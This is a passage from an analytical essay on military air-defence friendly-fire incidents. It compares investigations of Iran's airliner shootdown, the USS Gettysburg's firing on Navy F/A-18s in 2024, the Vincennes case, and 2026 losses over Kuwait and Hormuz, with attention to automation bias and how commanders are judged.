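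The account of the lost message is also uncertain. Hajizadeh mentioned possible jamming, but the team found no evidence of it and thought an overloaded network or an overworked command post was more likely. The team could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

### Testing the explanations in Tehran

If Iran's account is accurate, this operator broke his rules, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado followed theirs. Permissive rules therefore do not explain this shootdown. But the rule required him to hold fire while what he thought was a cruise missile flew towards the capital and nobody answered his call. Commanders who rely on such a rule need a second way to reach their crews, and the Canadian team saw no sign that a workable one existed.

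Like the Patriot crews, the operator had a false display, though in his case people had probably caused the fault by failing to align the equipment. Whether he showed automation bias depends on what else he could have checked. The Forensic Team points out that some Russian-designed SA-15 launchers, the type he was operating, can query an aircraft's transponder, and that a civilian aircraft would reply. Iran has not disclosed what steps he took to identify the target.

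Experts the team consulted thought the operator might have become fixated on targets in his assigned sector and missed signs that this one was an airliner taking off. That is close to scenario fulfilment. Hajizadeh said commanders had warned units several times of incoming cruise missiles, so the operator had been told to expect them. The experts were reasoning from the circumstances, whereas Fogarty's doctors could compare the crew's testimony with the tapes.

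The second missile is harder to attribute to haste. Air-defence crews often fire two missiles together and then check the result, but according to the Forensic Team, this operator appears to have fired one, seen that the target was still there, and fired another 30 seconds after the first. He had another chance to reconsider, although a target that survived a hit may have seemed even more dangerous.

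### Who answered for it

Iran's investigators belonged to the civil aviation authority, which is part of a government ministry. The Forensic Team reports that the investigators treated every military action except the operator's as outside their scope. Under international rules, accident investigations must not aim to assign blame, but a report that examines only the operator's decisions still places the blame on him. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused Iran of hiding senior officials behind "low-ranking scapegoats".

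Iran first charged six people and later indicted ten, without naming them or publishing the evidence. In April 2023 its judiciary announced that a military court had convicted ten people. The commander of the missile system received the longest prison sentence, and the other nine received between one and three years. No one in the American crews of 1988 or 2003 faced criminal charges. This difference is only weak evidence that the Iranian operator was more at fault, because bereaved families and foreign governments were also pressing Iran to punish somebody.

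### The Gettysburg opens fire

The USS Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Early on 22 December local time, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them.

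The two aviators in the first jet saw the missile change course towards them and ejected just before it struck. Both survived. The crew of the second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

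The Navy published a heavily redacted report of its investigation a year later. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, commanded a different carrier strike group. That put him further from the events than Fogarty had been in 1988, though he was still a naval officer investigating the Navy.

### Faulty equipment that the new watch trusted

The ship's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. Sometimes it displayed old replies, and sometimes it displayed no replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that only friendly aircraft can answer. Link 16, the data link ships and fighters use to share their positions and identities, was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it had been down for about three hours that evening.

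The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They labelled the jets "unknown". Some of the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

An invented example shows how much that belief mattered. Suppose there are ten friendly jets in the air for every enemy missile, and missiles never reply to IFF. If the equipment misses one friendly reply in a hundred, a silent contact is a missile about 91 per cent of the time. If it misses three in ten, the figure falls to 25 per cent. A crew that did not know about the fault could have mistaken a blank display for strong evidence of an attack when it was only weak evidence.

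The radar picture was also poor. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and had restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar plane overhead was having equipment problems. An aircraft about to land on the carrier descends towards it, as an attacking missile might.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is the clearest official finding of automation bias in any of these shootdowns. It also fits the definition more closely than the Tornado case does, because the investigators concluded that "multiple data points" indicated the jets were friendly and that the strike group had enough time to prevent the incident. The published version does not show most of those data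 points, so outsiders cannot judge how easily the crew could have used them.

Months before the investigation came out, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the radar reduction, and that another had recognised its radar emissions. Eyer wrote that the second operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. His sources were unnamed people with partial knowledge. The investigation confirmed the faults in IFF and the data link, but the published accounts of it do not mention these two operators.

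Eyer thought the Navy had rushed out software with serious faults and not told the ship about them. In 1988 senior officers had insisted that Aegis worked as designed, but this time Navy officials later acknowledged that the IFF problem affected other ships and that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. However, more than 30 American surface ships had taken part in sustained combat, and no other is known to have shot down an American jet, so the software fault alone probably doesn't explain the shootdown.

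### Training, fatigue and the missing order to stop

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and it had no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The air-defence plan did not reach every unit. One strike group official told investigators that he or she would have liked more than two days for the ships to practise together.

Investigators also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and stepping in when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. By Eyer's account, a woman aboard the Truman announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. Similarly, an officer on the Vincennes called out "possible COMAIR" once and nobody followed up.

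After the first launch, somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order in the third or fourth minute could have helped only the third aircraft. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the finding that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

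This investigation emphasized stress less than Fogarty's did. Business Insider reported that crew fatigue may have played a role, and investigators thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch's understanding of events. Shortly before the shootdown, the crew had been defending the carrier against real drones and missiles. But the investigators did not treat strain as an excuse, and the false belief about IFF could have misled a rested crew too.

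Soon after the Gettysburg incident, a Forces News article stated the 1988 finding about stress more firmly than the original report had. It quoted the Vincennes report as concluding that stress and distortion of data "played a major role", but Fogarty had written "may have played".

### What the captain could have known

The investigators judged the captain, Justin Hodges, by the "totality of information available" to him, and condemned the decision to fire. They also judged his preparation, because they thought he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with his equipment and watch teams beforehand. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited him, and that his team could not help him recover his understanding of the situation.

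Crowe had applied a different standard in 1988, when he defended Rogers "given what was in his mind at the time". Swapping the two standards would probably reverse both verdicts. Rogers would probably be faulted, because the information available aboard the Vincennes included a steady climb, a civilian code and an officer's warning that the contact might be an airliner. If Hodges shared his crew's belief that the friendly jets had landed and that missiles were approaching the carrier, Crowe's test would probably have cleared him.

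| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 | None |
| Basis for judging the captain | What he had been told and believed | All the information available to him |
| Verdict on his decision | Prudent | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |
| Verdict on his superiors | No negligence | The strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot |
| Known penalties | One letter of censure, later withdrawn | "Accountability actions" that the Navy will not describe |

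The newer standard is better at exposing a captain's failure to ask questions, but it is also more vulnerable to hindsight. "Available" could mean that Hodges had the facts himself, or that somebody aboard had them and never told him. Those are very different failings, and the redactions make it difficult to tell which the investigators meant.

Outcome bias cannot explain why the Navy was harsher about the incident in which nobody died, but the Navy's interests might. In 1988 a finding against Rogers would have strengthened a foreign government's case over 290 deaths, whereas the victims in 2024 were the Navy's own aviators. Investigators found that some of them were upset at an apparent lack of accountability. Naval attitudes may also have changed, particularly after two collisions in 2017 killed 17 sailors and led to criticism of training and overwork. Two cases are too few to separate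 these possibilities from real differences between the captains.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed the Gettysburg investigation. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group. Crist and Crowe made no comparable admission in their endorsements of Fogarty's report.

It is unclear whether Hodges was punished. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him of his post in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy withheld the names and punishments of everyone involved. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions training, backup and cohesion in its summary of the causes, but not the IFF fault or the captain's decision.

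### Friendly aircraft lost in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six aviators ejected safely. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The command had not yet established the cause.

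Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) treated the shootdown as a sign of the dangers of AI and reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible. The article conceded that the cause was unknown and mentioned a rival report blaming a Kuwaiti fighter. Sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected a fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command declined to comment on the suspicion. If a fighter was responsible, Patriot's software played no part in the losses.

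Another American jet, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. Central Command's preliminary finding attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), so this was not a failure of ground or naval air defences. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now intends to replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term describes the mistake as one of targeting, but investigators have not yet published why the other crew fired.
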